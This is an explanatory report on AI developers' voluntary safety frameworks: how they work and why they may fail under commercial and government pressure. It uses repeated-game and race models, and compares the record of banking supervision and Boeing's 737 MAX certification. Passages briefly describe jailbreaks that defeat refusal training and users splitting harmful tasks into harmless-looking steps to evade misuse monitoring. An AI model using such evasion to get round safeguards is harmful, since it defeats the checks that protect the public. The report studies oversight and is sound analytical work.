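# AI developers' voluntary safety programmes under commercial and government pressure

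## What voluntary safety programmes contain and how pressure tests them

A voluntary AI safety programme is the set of tests, rules and restrictions that a company applies to its own AI models to keep them from causing serious harm. The companies that matter most here are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They test models for dangerous abilities before release, publish rules on what they will do if they find any, and forbid customers certain uses. Some of this is now law in the European Union, whose AI Act entered into force in 2024, and in California and South Korea. However, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that most efforts to manage the risks of AI remain voluntary. When a company applies and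 checks its own rules, it practises self-regulation, and it is an open question whether AI companies will continue to do so when keeping the rules becomes expensive.

### The promises since 2023

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight joint commitments, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out. They promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers; to share information about risks with one another and with governments; to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers produced in training that are needed to run a copy of the model; and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on significant new models, research societal risks, and build systems that help with problems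 such as climate change and cancer. Commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same issues came into force.

Eight more companies signed the White House's voluntary commitments in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The paper gives the signatories' public record an average score of 53% and calls the lack of any mechanism to monitor the commitments a key design flaw.

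The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 went further because they covered what companies should do if a model turns out to be too dangerous. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, lists sixteen companies that agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Each company also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if no measure could keep the risk below them. The text allows the companies' approaches to "evolve in the future" if the companies explain the changes publicly.

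Some companies already had such a framework. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. One of the people who developed the idea with METR explains in the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policies were meant as "forcing functions", because a company that has declared a model unsafe to train without certain protections has a reason to build them quickly. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to both METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The frameworks differ on whether the company commits to stopping, which is the point that matters most under pressure. In METR's comparison, nine of the twelve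 contain conditions for calling off a release and eight contain conditions for halting development. Cohere's contains neither, so the company has made no commitment to stop that a rival's launch could pressure it to break.

### One model from training to release

Testing begins while the model is still in development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the acceleration of AI research itself. Every model within its scope goes through automated tests, and OpenAI decides in advance what score signals a possible danger. Where doubt remains, the company can order a "deep dive", such as a study in a biology laboratory. The testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request, since an attacker may find a way round refusals, and OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound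 on what the model can do. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. Employees can ask for a summary, and OpenAI commits to publishing the scope and results of testing for major releases. If a company skips testing, the programme's safeguards are not triggered, because they depend on the results.

Red-teaming is less standardised. People or programs try to make the model cause harm or get round its safeguards, often with a jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats the model's training to refuse. Unlike a fixed test, red-teamers can adapt to the model. However, Bengio and colleagues point out that the choice of team, its instructions, the number of attempts and the tools available can all change the outcome, and that a team which finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. The company usually makes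 these choices. It also decides how much outsiders can test. OpenAI, for example, promises independent tests of dangerous capabilities only where it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". If a company skips red-teaming, users and attackers may be the first to find the flaws, and the public may learn that it was skipped only by noticing that the company's report doesn't mention it.

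The thresholds in the safety framework set out what the company must do if its findings show that a model has reached a given capability. At OpenAI, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI may then release it only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. The "Critical" level in cybersecurity covers, among other things, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. At that level the framework also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached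 the Critical level. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described more urgent work on safeguards across all stages of training.

The thresholds are public, but the company that wrote them also decides whether a model has crossed them. OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment" as well as scores, and AI frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits that Bengio and colleagues find in aviation and nuclear power. A threshold can therefore fail even when no test is skipped, if the people interpreting an ambiguous result choose the reading that suits them.

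Once a model has crossed a threshold, the company must choose safeguards and argue that they suffice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists several for models that could help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons: classifiers (separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), exemptions for trusted users only, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and protection of the weights against theft. Developers combine several safeguards because no single one is reliable. Bengio and colleagues write that attacks succeed less often than they did, but still at a relatively high rate. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on the planned safeguards and can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stronger measures. The company publishes a description, which it may shorten to protect safety or trade secrets.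 A release without adequate safeguards would breach the framework, but outsiders could establish the breach only if they could test the model themselves or if an employee spoke up.

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the final decision to release a model normally rests with executives who also have to worry about revenue and rivals. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the company's risk assessment and make the final decision on the resulting deployment plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must give their own approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on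 the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. Executives can make the release decision before the tests are complete or against the advice they receive. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for outsiders to validate a developer's judgment of acceptable risk before release.

On release day, the developer publishes a system card reporting the model's test results and safeguards. The developer decides what goes in it, and a test missing from a published card is much harder to notice than a missing card. Anthropic now also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and everyone else receives a redacted version. Outside review is compulsory only when the report covers highly capable models and the redactions are significant, or when the trust asks for it. The research organisation GovAI values the added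 transparency but observes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the reports still rest largely on the company's own account.

After a model is released, the programme depends on usage restrictions and monitoring. A usage restriction is a rule in a policy or contract that forbids customers certain applications, though the model itself may not stop a customer from breaking it. The company writes the rule and decides whether to enforce it, for instance by closing an account. General policies are usually public, but the terms agreed with one large customer may be known only to the two parties. Anthropic assigns its Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts for consistency with its safety policy. Companies use monitoring to detect violations. Automated systems scan for signs of misuse, but a user who splits a harmful task into harmless-looking steps is difficult to catch. If a company neglects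 monitoring, misuse can continue without its knowledge or anyone else's. Developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their monitoring.

For most of the period since 2023, a company that skipped one of these steps risked little more than damage to its reputation and complaints from its own staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both have channels for employees to report breaches, and Anthropic has committed to commissioning an outside check of its procedures about once a year. The law has begun to change this. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, so a developer that breaks the rules in its framework may also be breaking the law. Developers still choose much of what their frameworks contain. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document matching its practices to Californian and European requirements. It noted that some of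 its internal practices go beyond those requirements, and these additional practices remain voluntary.

### Rivals, customers and governments

Pressure on these programmes comes from three sources. The companies discuss pressure from rivals most openly. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own requirements, under stated conditions, if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

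Customers and investors apply more ordinary, commercial pressure. Filters use extra computing power, monitoring sometimes obstructs legitimate research, and a model held back for another round of tests brings in no revenue in the meantime. Anthropic acknowledges that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

Governments can push developers to strengthen their safety programmes or to weaken them. The White House presented the 2023 commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, and the Californian and European laws also require more of developers. However, a government may also be a large customer that wants a model without the developer's restrictions, and it may use powers that no other customer has to force or block a release.

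### When a promise has held

A commitment has held only if the company kept it when breaking it would have avoided a real setback, such as a delayed launch, a lost contract or a conflict with a government. Suppose that a developer promises not to release any model that scores above 60% on a certain virology test until it has installed special filters. Over two years it releases four models, none of which scores above 30%. The developer has kept its word, but no launch ever had to wait for the filters, so nobody has learned whether it would keep the promise under pressure. Some of the 2023 promises were hardly tested at all. For example, the companies already had good commercial reasons to build AI that helps with cancer detection, as they had committed to do. It can also be difficult for outsiders to tell whether a company gave anything up to keep a promise, because a company that delays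 a model for technical reasons may present the delay as caution.

Suppose the developer's fifth model scores 65% when the filters are two months from ready and a rival is about to launch. If the developer waits for the filters, it has kept its promise. If it releases the model at once, it has broken the promise. If it saw the result coming and raised the threshold to 80% beforehand, it has rewritten the promise before it applied, so no breach occurs. If it withholds the model until a government orders it to hand the model over, it has been overruled, which shows something about the limits of its power but little about its willingness to keep its word.

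Rewriting is the hardest of these to judge, partly because the companies have always reserved the right to do it. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The July 2026 version separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that the company cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic's reason is that pausing alone would be dangerous, though it adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company would not follow in practice, but worried that other developers would use the change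 as an excuse to weaken their own.

Both points have merit, and much depends on timing. A company that changes a rule long before any model approaches the limit it sets may be responding to better knowledge of the risks. Making the same change after internal tests show that a model will exceed the limit is much closer to a breach. Outsiders often cannot tell which has happened, because they see test results only when the company publishes them. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its rules on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

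## Why a promise kept in calm conditions can break under pressure

In the earlier example, a developer's fifth model scores 65% on the virology test while a rival prepares to launch. Releasing the model without the filters would bring in revenue at once. The drawbacks would come later, as rivals dropped their own restrictions and customers or governments lost trust. Economists study such choices with repeated games, mathematical models in which the same players meet repeatedly and can respond to each other's earlier actions. These models leave out most of what happens inside a company, but they show how a promise can hold for years and then break even though nobody's character has changed.

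### Calm and crisis in a repeated game

Suppose several developers have promised not to release dangerous models without safeguards. A company earns R in each period while it and its rivals keep their promises. If it breaks its promise, it earns a larger amount, T, for one period. Its rivals then give up their promises for good, and the company earns only P, which is less than R, in every later period.

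The company's choice depends on how much it cares about the future. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures this. If δ is 0.8, an income of 10 in the next period is worth 8 today, and the same income one period later is worth 6.4. Keeping the promise for ever is therefore worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Breaking it is worth T now plus δP/(1 − δ) later. The company keeps its promise if

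R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and rearranging gives the condition

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Let R be 10, T be 15 and P be 6. The threshold is then 5/9, or about 0.56, so a company with a δ of 0.8 keeps its promise. Suppose a crisis raises T to 40, perhaps because a rival is about to capture the market. The threshold rises to 30/34, or about 0.88, and the same company breaks its promise, even though it is as patient as before and its rivals would punish it just as severely.

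| Situation | Value of keeping | Value of breaking | Lowest δ at which the company keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm (T = 15) | 50 | 15 + 24 = 39 | 0.56 |
| Crisis (T = 40) | 50 | 40 + 24 = 64 | 0.88 |
| Crisis with a certain penalty of 14 | 50 | 26 + 24 = 50 | 0.80 |

A penalty of 14 cuts the gain from breaking the promise to 26, which leaves the company indifferent between breaking the promise and keeping it. Any larger penalty makes keeping it the better choice. This assumes the penalty is certain. If the company expects to escape it half the time, the penalty must be 28 to have the same effect.

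These numbers are only an illustration, but economists have studied the same mechanism in real markets. Rotemberg and Saloner's *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984) analyses companies that tacitly keep their prices high. The reward for undercutting the others depends on demand today, while the punishment depends on the demand that companies expect later, so cheating is most tempting in a boom. Rotemberg and Saloner found support for this in the American railways of the 1880s, the car industry of the 1950s and the price of cement, which tended to move against the business cycle even though the industry had a reputation for price wars in recessions. In their model, companies preserve the arrangement by lowering their prices during a boom, so that there is less to gain from cheating. AI developers could similarly agree on weaker safety rules that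 they would be able to keep in a crisis. Such rules would be more likely to hold but would protect the public less.

Laboratory experiments partly support the threshold. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 papers in which 2,415 people made more than 157,000 choices in games of this type. Among participants playing their seventh game, 49% cooperated in the first round if δ was high enough to make mutual cooperation worthwhile, compared with 14% if it was not. Many people defected even when δ was high enough, partly because a player cannot be sure what the other will do. Suppose a company earns only 2 in a period when it keeps its promise and its rival does not. If the company thinks the rival is as likely to defect from the start as to cooperate until the company defects, the threshold in calm conditions rises from 0.56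 to 0.69.

The calculation also assumes that rivals notice a breach immediately. If a company could hide a breach for three periods and earn 15 in each, breaking the promise would be worth about 52, compared with 50 for keeping it. A company that expects to keep a breach secret can therefore gain by breaking its promise even without a crisis.

### When the race seems nearly over

The value of δ depends both on the company's patience and on how likely it thinks the game is to continue. If it expects one developer to gain an unassailable lead soon, it has less reason to worry about how rivals will treat it afterwards. Suppose the company with a δ of 0.8 comes to believe that there is a one-in-three chance in each period that someone will win the race outright. Whether or not that belief is correct, the company's effective δ falls to 0.8 × 2/3, or about 0.53. This is below the calm threshold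 of 0.56, so the company breaks its promise even though T has not risen.

If everyone knows which round will be the last, cooperation can unravel from the end. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round because no punishment can follow. Players who foresee this have no reason to cooperate in the round before either, and so on back to the start. People do not reason this way immediately. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that participants learned to cooperate until some late round and then stop, and that the first defection came earlier as they gained experience. AI developers do not know when their race will end, or whether it will, so this reasoning does not fully apply to them, but it applies more to a company that becomes confident about the date.

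### Time inconsistency

A company can also make a promise sincerely and later find that breaking it is the best choice, even if events unfold exactly as it expected. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, described this problem, known as time inconsistency, in government policy. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, and it could announce that it will never pay for dams there. Once people have built the houses, however, protecting them is the best policy. People foresee this, so they build, and the government then builds the dams. The government makes the best decision available at each moment, so, as Kydland and Prescott stress, policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" for this to happen.

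A promise to withhold dangerous models can benefit a company early by attracting employees who care about safety, reassuring regulators and encouraging rivals to show restraint. By the time the company has a dangerous model, it has already received many of these benefits, and keeping the promise means giving up revenue. Outsiders who foresee this will have little trust in the promise from the start. A company that intends to keep its word therefore has an interest in making the promise hard to withdraw.

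Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in an emergency. They suggested, for example, a two-year delay before a new rule takes effect. Anthropic's policy requires no such delay. AI developers have good reasons not to copy the proposal exactly. Knowledge about AI risks changes quickly, so a rule written two years ago may require useless tests or miss a new danger. An emergency exception would also be hard to draft, because a company under pressure is likely to regard a rival's lead as an emergency.

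### The race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme situation, a single race with no later rounds. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

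A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se to it, so the expected gain is εse/μ. On the other hand, each of the n teams already had a 1/n chance of winning, and the cut adds a risk of ε in that case, for an expected loss of ε/n. No team wants to change its safety level when gain and loss are equal, which happens at

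s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this number is above 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, both choose full safety and the risk disappears. A higher μ also reduces the risk, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, because a team that discovers it is weak takes more risks to compensate. The risk is also 67% if every team knows everyone's capability, because a leader with a close rival has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill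 matters a great deal. In that case, a reckless, weak team is less likely to win against a large field.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the first AI is so powerful that nothing after the race matters, and that only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. The teams in the model also have no customers to lose, no laws to obey and no way to punish one another. The model therefore describes companies that see the next system as decisive. The repeated game is a better fit for companies that expect to sell comparable models for many years.

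Later models show how much the assumption of a single race matters. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of safety research. In the equilibria they study, firms race if the risk is low and go slower if it is high, while at intermediate levels either can happen. More patient firms find the slower pace easier to sustain. Secrecy makes it harder, since a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Information therefore helps in a continuing race, because firms can use it to detect cheating and react, whereas it does harm in a single race, where a team can use it only to decide how much to risk.

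*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. Participants responded to their opponent's previous choice, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This suggests that the same person may act differently when ahead and when behind, although a game with volunteers cannot show how a large company would behave.

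### What a clean record can show

Most of the record that outsiders can examine comes from periods when developers gave up little by keeping their promises. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to have a δ of 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. A company with a δ of 0.5 breaks its promise even in calm conditions, and only a company with a δ of 0.95 keeps it in the crisis. If the developer keeps its promise in calm conditions, the observer can rule out 0.5, and the probability that the developer would also keep it in the crisis rises from one third to one half. Further calm years don't change that probability, because companies with a δ of 0.8 or 0.95 both keep their promises until the pressure rises.

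A company's conduct under moderate pressure is better evidence of its δ than its conduct in calm conditions. If T rises to 30, the threshold is 0.83, so a company that still keeps its promise cannot have a δ of 0.8. But outsiders seldom know how high T was, and the company's own executives may not know in advance how they would act.

A calm period can still provide evidence of how well a developer has prepared. A developer that has already built filters, trained testers and given someone the authority to delay a launch will lose less by keeping its promise in a crisis. These investments reduce the difference between T and R. A developer's spending on safeguards is therefore better evidence of its future conduct than the fact that it has not broken any rules.

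### What could outweigh the temptation

So far the company has had little to lose by breaking its promise except its rivals' cooperation. Real companies can also lose customers and staff, and they have to answer to courts. In the example, the crisis makes breaking the promise worth 64 and keeping it worth 50, so these further losses must total at least 14 to remove the incentive to break it.

Damage to the company's reputation would reduce P, its income after a breach. To outweigh the temptation to break its promise, the damage would have to reduce P permanently from 6 to 2.5. If people forgot the breach after three periods, the damage would have to exceed 7 in each of those periods, which is more than the company would otherwise earn. Concern for reputation also deters a breach only if outsiders can recognise one. A company may escape much of the blame if it rewrites its rules first or breaks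 its promise at the same time as everyone else.

Customers who pay extra for safety would increase R instead. They would have to raise the company's income from 10 to 12.8 in every period, a premium of 28%, and withdraw all of that extra income after a breach. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a sharper reaction: a team that neglects safety may be exposed, and then nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. If exposure cost the company in the example its whole crisis gain of 40, a 35% chance of exposure would be enough to deter it. This condition is hard to meet when customers cannot easily judge whether a model is safe, or when an important customer wants fewer restrictions.

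Employees may notice a breach long before customers do. If enough of them were ready to resign, the company could face a loss at the time it decides whether to break its promise. To deter the breach, the departures would have to cost the company 14, about a third of what it stood to gain. That is plausible for a developer that depends on a few researchers who are hard to replace, particularly if they would take their skills to a rival. It is less plausible if the staff also believe their company must win, or own shares that would rise in value after the launch.

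Liability makes a company pay for harm that would otherwise fall on other people. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds in which participants who skip precautions risk a setback of their own, and the risk grows with the number of violations. A lawsuit can have a similar effect, but usually only after a long delay and with an uncertain result. If a breach has a one-in-four chance of leading to a judgment three periods later, the damages would have to be about 109 to deter the company today. That is far more than its remaining business would be worth after the breach, so the company might not be able to pay.

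None of these forces has to be enough on its own. A fall in P from 6 to 5 costs the company 4, so resignations costing another 4 and an expected legal bill of 6 would close the gap. But one crisis can weaken all these forces at once. If customers urgently want the new model, staff fear losing to a rival and the government welcomes the launch, the company may expect little punishment from anyone.

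Rivals might also copy a company's higher standard. Anthropic's leaders have called this a "race to the top", in which a developer that adopts a higher standard and still succeeds commercially puts pressure on others to match it. If they do, caution no longer puts the company at a competitive disadvantage, and T falls. In the example, it would have to fall from 40 to 26. The spread of safety frameworks after Anthropic's first one is some evidence of copying, although the Seoul commitments also played a part. But a company gives up much less by publishing a framework than by delaying a model, and rivals can copy a weaker rule as easily as a stronger one.

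*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that one company's example is enough. In its model, when one developer adopts the pace that would be best for all of them together, its rivals slow down only part of the way. In an illustrative scenario, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and a common rule would extend this to 69 months. The scenario is not a forecast, and Gan leaves income from customers out of the developers' goals, so the model cannot show whether customers would reward the more careful company. The model is also about the pace of research, and developers give up more by slowing research than by adopting most of the practices that companies have copied so far.

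Fear of a shared disaster could change the game more fundamentally, so that a company wants to stop as long as its rivals stop. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but doubted that such a deal could be enforced. Their answers committed them to nothing, but they are consistent with such a game. Self-interest alone may not produce it. In the example, a company that cared only about its own earnings would still break its promise unless it saw at least a 58% chance that the breach would destroy all its future income. A much smaller chance would be enough if its leaders also cared about the people whom a disaster would kill.

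Even companies that want to stop together need to trust one another and to find out quickly when a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms that would both prefer to stop may still race until disaster strikes if this news travels too slowly, or if each thinks it too likely that the other will never stop. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm is then tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

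## How self-regulation fared in banking, aviation, chemicals and nuclear power

Banks, aircraft makers, chemical companies and nuclear utilities have all done some of their own safety checks, and most have at some point had a strong financial reason to do them badly. Their record shows how the incentives described above work in practice. The industries differed in who did the checking, what happened to companies that fell short and how hard companies competed.

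### Five investment banks and their volunteer supervisor

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers and for themselves. In the early 2000s the largest broker-dealers belonged to investment banks such as Goldman Sachs and Lehman Brothers. No law required the parent companies of these banks to keep a minimum of capital or cash across the whole group, as the SEC explained in 2008. The agency had therefore created a voluntary scheme in 2004, the Consolidated Supervised Entity programme, which the five largest investment banks joined.

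*SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an audit by the SEC's Office of Inspector General, gives two reasons why investment banks joined the agency's voluntary supervision programme. The European Union was going to restrict the operations of American banks that had no group-wide supervisor at home, and members of the programme could use their own mathematical models to calculate their capital.

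Capital is what a company owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before creditors do. Under the standard rule, a broker-dealer calculated its net capital by subtracting a fixed percentage of the value of each security it held, called a haircut, in case the price fell before it could sell. Suppose a broker-dealer has $10 billion in capital and haircuts of $4 billion, which leaves net capital of $6 billion. *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?* (Kwak, 2012) quotes the SEC's estimate that the new method would reduce such deductions by about 40% on average. The haircuts would then fall to $2.4 billion and net capital would rise to $7.6 billion, although the company held the same securities. Its parent could use the extra $1.6 billion elsewhere.

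In exchange, each bank accepted inspections and agreed to keep its group-wide capital at or above 10% of its risk-weighted assets. It also had to hold enough cash and easily sold securities to survive for a year without unsecured loans. This reserve had to be at least $5 billion for Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five, and at least $10 billion for the others.

The SEC assigned about 25 people to check all this. Thirteen, in teams of three, met the banks' managers and read their reports, and seven inspected the banks. The SEC approved four of the five banks, including Bear Stearns, before it had finished inspecting them. Its staff also let the banks' internal auditors do work that the rules reserved for external auditors.

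While markets were calm, the supervisors saw much of what later went wrong. They knew that Bear Stearns was buying more and more mortgage securities, sometimes beyond its own internal limits, and that its risk managers were short of staff, at times lacked expertise in mortgages, and worked so close to the traders that their independence was in doubt. The Inspector General found that the supervisors discussed these risks but did not make the bank reduce them. The auditors also found no sign that the supervisors had pressed the bank to raise more capital before March 2008. The supervisors behaved as though they had no power to do so while the bank's capital ratio stayed above 10%.

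After two of its hedge funds collapsed in June 2007, Bear Stearns built up its reserve of cash and liquid securities. The reserve rose from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to $21 billion in early March 2008, more than four times the required amount. In the week of 10 March, rumours spread that the bank was running out of money. Lenders refused to renew even loans backed by high-quality securities worth more than the loan. That Friday the bank needed emergency funding from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and on Sunday JP Morgan agreed to buy it. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC What Wasn't Working and Why* (2009) quotes Erik Sirri, who headed the SEC division in charge of the programme, as explaining that supervisors had not expected a run on a securities firm with plenty of capital.

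Bear Stearns met the capital and liquidity requirements until it collapsed, according to its own figures. The Inspector General did not recalculate those figures or claim to have established why the bank collapsed. But he concluded that a bank whose lenders would not lend to it without collateral had too little capital for its business, whatever its official ratio. Sirri's division called the report fundamentally flawed, though it accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it.

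Bear Stearns failed even though it had met the requirements it agreed to. Those requirements were based on two false assumptions, that secured loans would always be available and that a crisis would take about a year to unfold. Similarly, an AI model could pass every test in its developer's safety framework and then cause a kind of disaster that nobody had thought to test for.

By late September 2008, Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a takeover, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were moving to compulsory supervision by the Federal Reserve. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, ended the SEC's voluntary supervision programme. In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said that "voluntary regulation does not work" and argued that letting banks withdraw from the programme had weakened its authority.

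Cox's verdict carries weight because he had run the programme, but he blamed its design rather than how his agency had used it. Compulsory supervision did not prevent failures either. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2009 that large institutions had failed or nearly failed despite a mandatory limit on their borrowing. It also cited an official finding that the regulator of IndyMac, a mortgage lender, had been slow to act when the lender's capital ran low.

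### The dispute over the 2004 rule

Many accounts of the financial crisis blame the 2004 rule for allowing the banks to borrow more. The usual measure of borrowing is the leverage ratio, which is total assets divided by owners' equity. Bear Stearns had a ratio of about 33 to 1 before it collapsed, so a fall of just over 3% in the value of its assets would have wiped out its equity.

Lee Pickard, who held Sirri's post at the SEC in the 1970s, made the accusation most prominently. The New York Sun's *Ex-SEC Official Blames Agency for Blow-Up* reports his claim that the change led to the failure of Lehman Brothers, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch. Sirri answered that the SEC "did not undo any leverage restrictions in 2004", and the economist Andrew Lo later presented Pickard's claim as an error that others repeated without checking.

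Sirri was right that the SEC had not removed a general cap on leverage. The ratio that critics often cite, which limited debt to 15 times net capital (or 12 in some accounts), applied to broker-dealers, not their parent companies. Broker-dealers could also choose a different test based on what their customers owed them, and SEC staff told GAO that most of those with customer accounts used it. GAO found that neither the banks nor their broker-dealers had faced an explicit leverage limit that applied regardless of risk, before or after 2004. But Kwak points out that the SEC had let broker-dealers make smaller deductions for risk ("haircuts") when counting their capital, which allowed them to support more assets with the same money.

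GAO's figures for four of the five banks show why the argument has lasted.

| Assets per $1 of equity | 1998 | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 34.5 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Lehman Brothers | 28.4 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 30.7 |
| Merrill Lynch | 30.9 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 31.9 |
| Morgan Stanley | 22.5 | 27.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |

Leverage rose at all four banks between 2004 and 2007, but three of them had been more leveraged in 1998, under the old rule, than they were at the end of 2006. Almost all of Merrill Lynch's increase came in 2007, when mortgage losses were reducing its equity. SEC staff told GAO that the broker-dealers generally had not used the new method to take larger positions, and officials of one bank attributed its higher leverage to market conditions and business opportunities. Both the SEC staff and the bank officials had an interest in saying so. Still, the figures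 support Kwak's doubt that anyone can tell how much the rule contributed.

The programme set no leverage limit of its own, and the supervisors did not ask Bear Stearns to borrow less, although they knew the bank's leverage was high. The banks had agreed to supervision by an agency that acted as though it could not ask for more than its own minimum standard.

### Boeing employees who certified Boeing's aircraft

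Boeing's certification of the 737 MAX resembles an AI safety programme less closely, because Boeing was acting under legally delegated authority. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes binding safety rules for aircraft and can ground them, but the law allows it to appoint a manufacturer's employees to check much of the work on its behalf. AI developers, by contrast, usually write their own thresholds. In both arrangements, people must decide whether a product is safe enough while working for the company that wants to sell it.

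Boeing selected the employees who would act for the FAA. The system had long appeared to work. American passenger airlines went more than nine years without a fatal accident after February 2009, and delegation spared the FAA from employing specialists in every part of a modern aircraft.

Boeing came under pressure from Airbus, which in December 2010 launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling short-haul jet. Within months American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, was preparing to buy it. Boeing responded in 2011 by fitting new engines to the 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of developing a new aircraft. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* summarises the House Transportation Committee's later finding that Boeing rushed the programme to compete with Airbus. The committee's *Final Committee Report*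 devotes a chapter to production pressure and describes a countdown clock in a conference room and a contract that would have cost Boeing $1 million per aircraft if Southwest Airlines' pilots had needed simulator training for the new model.

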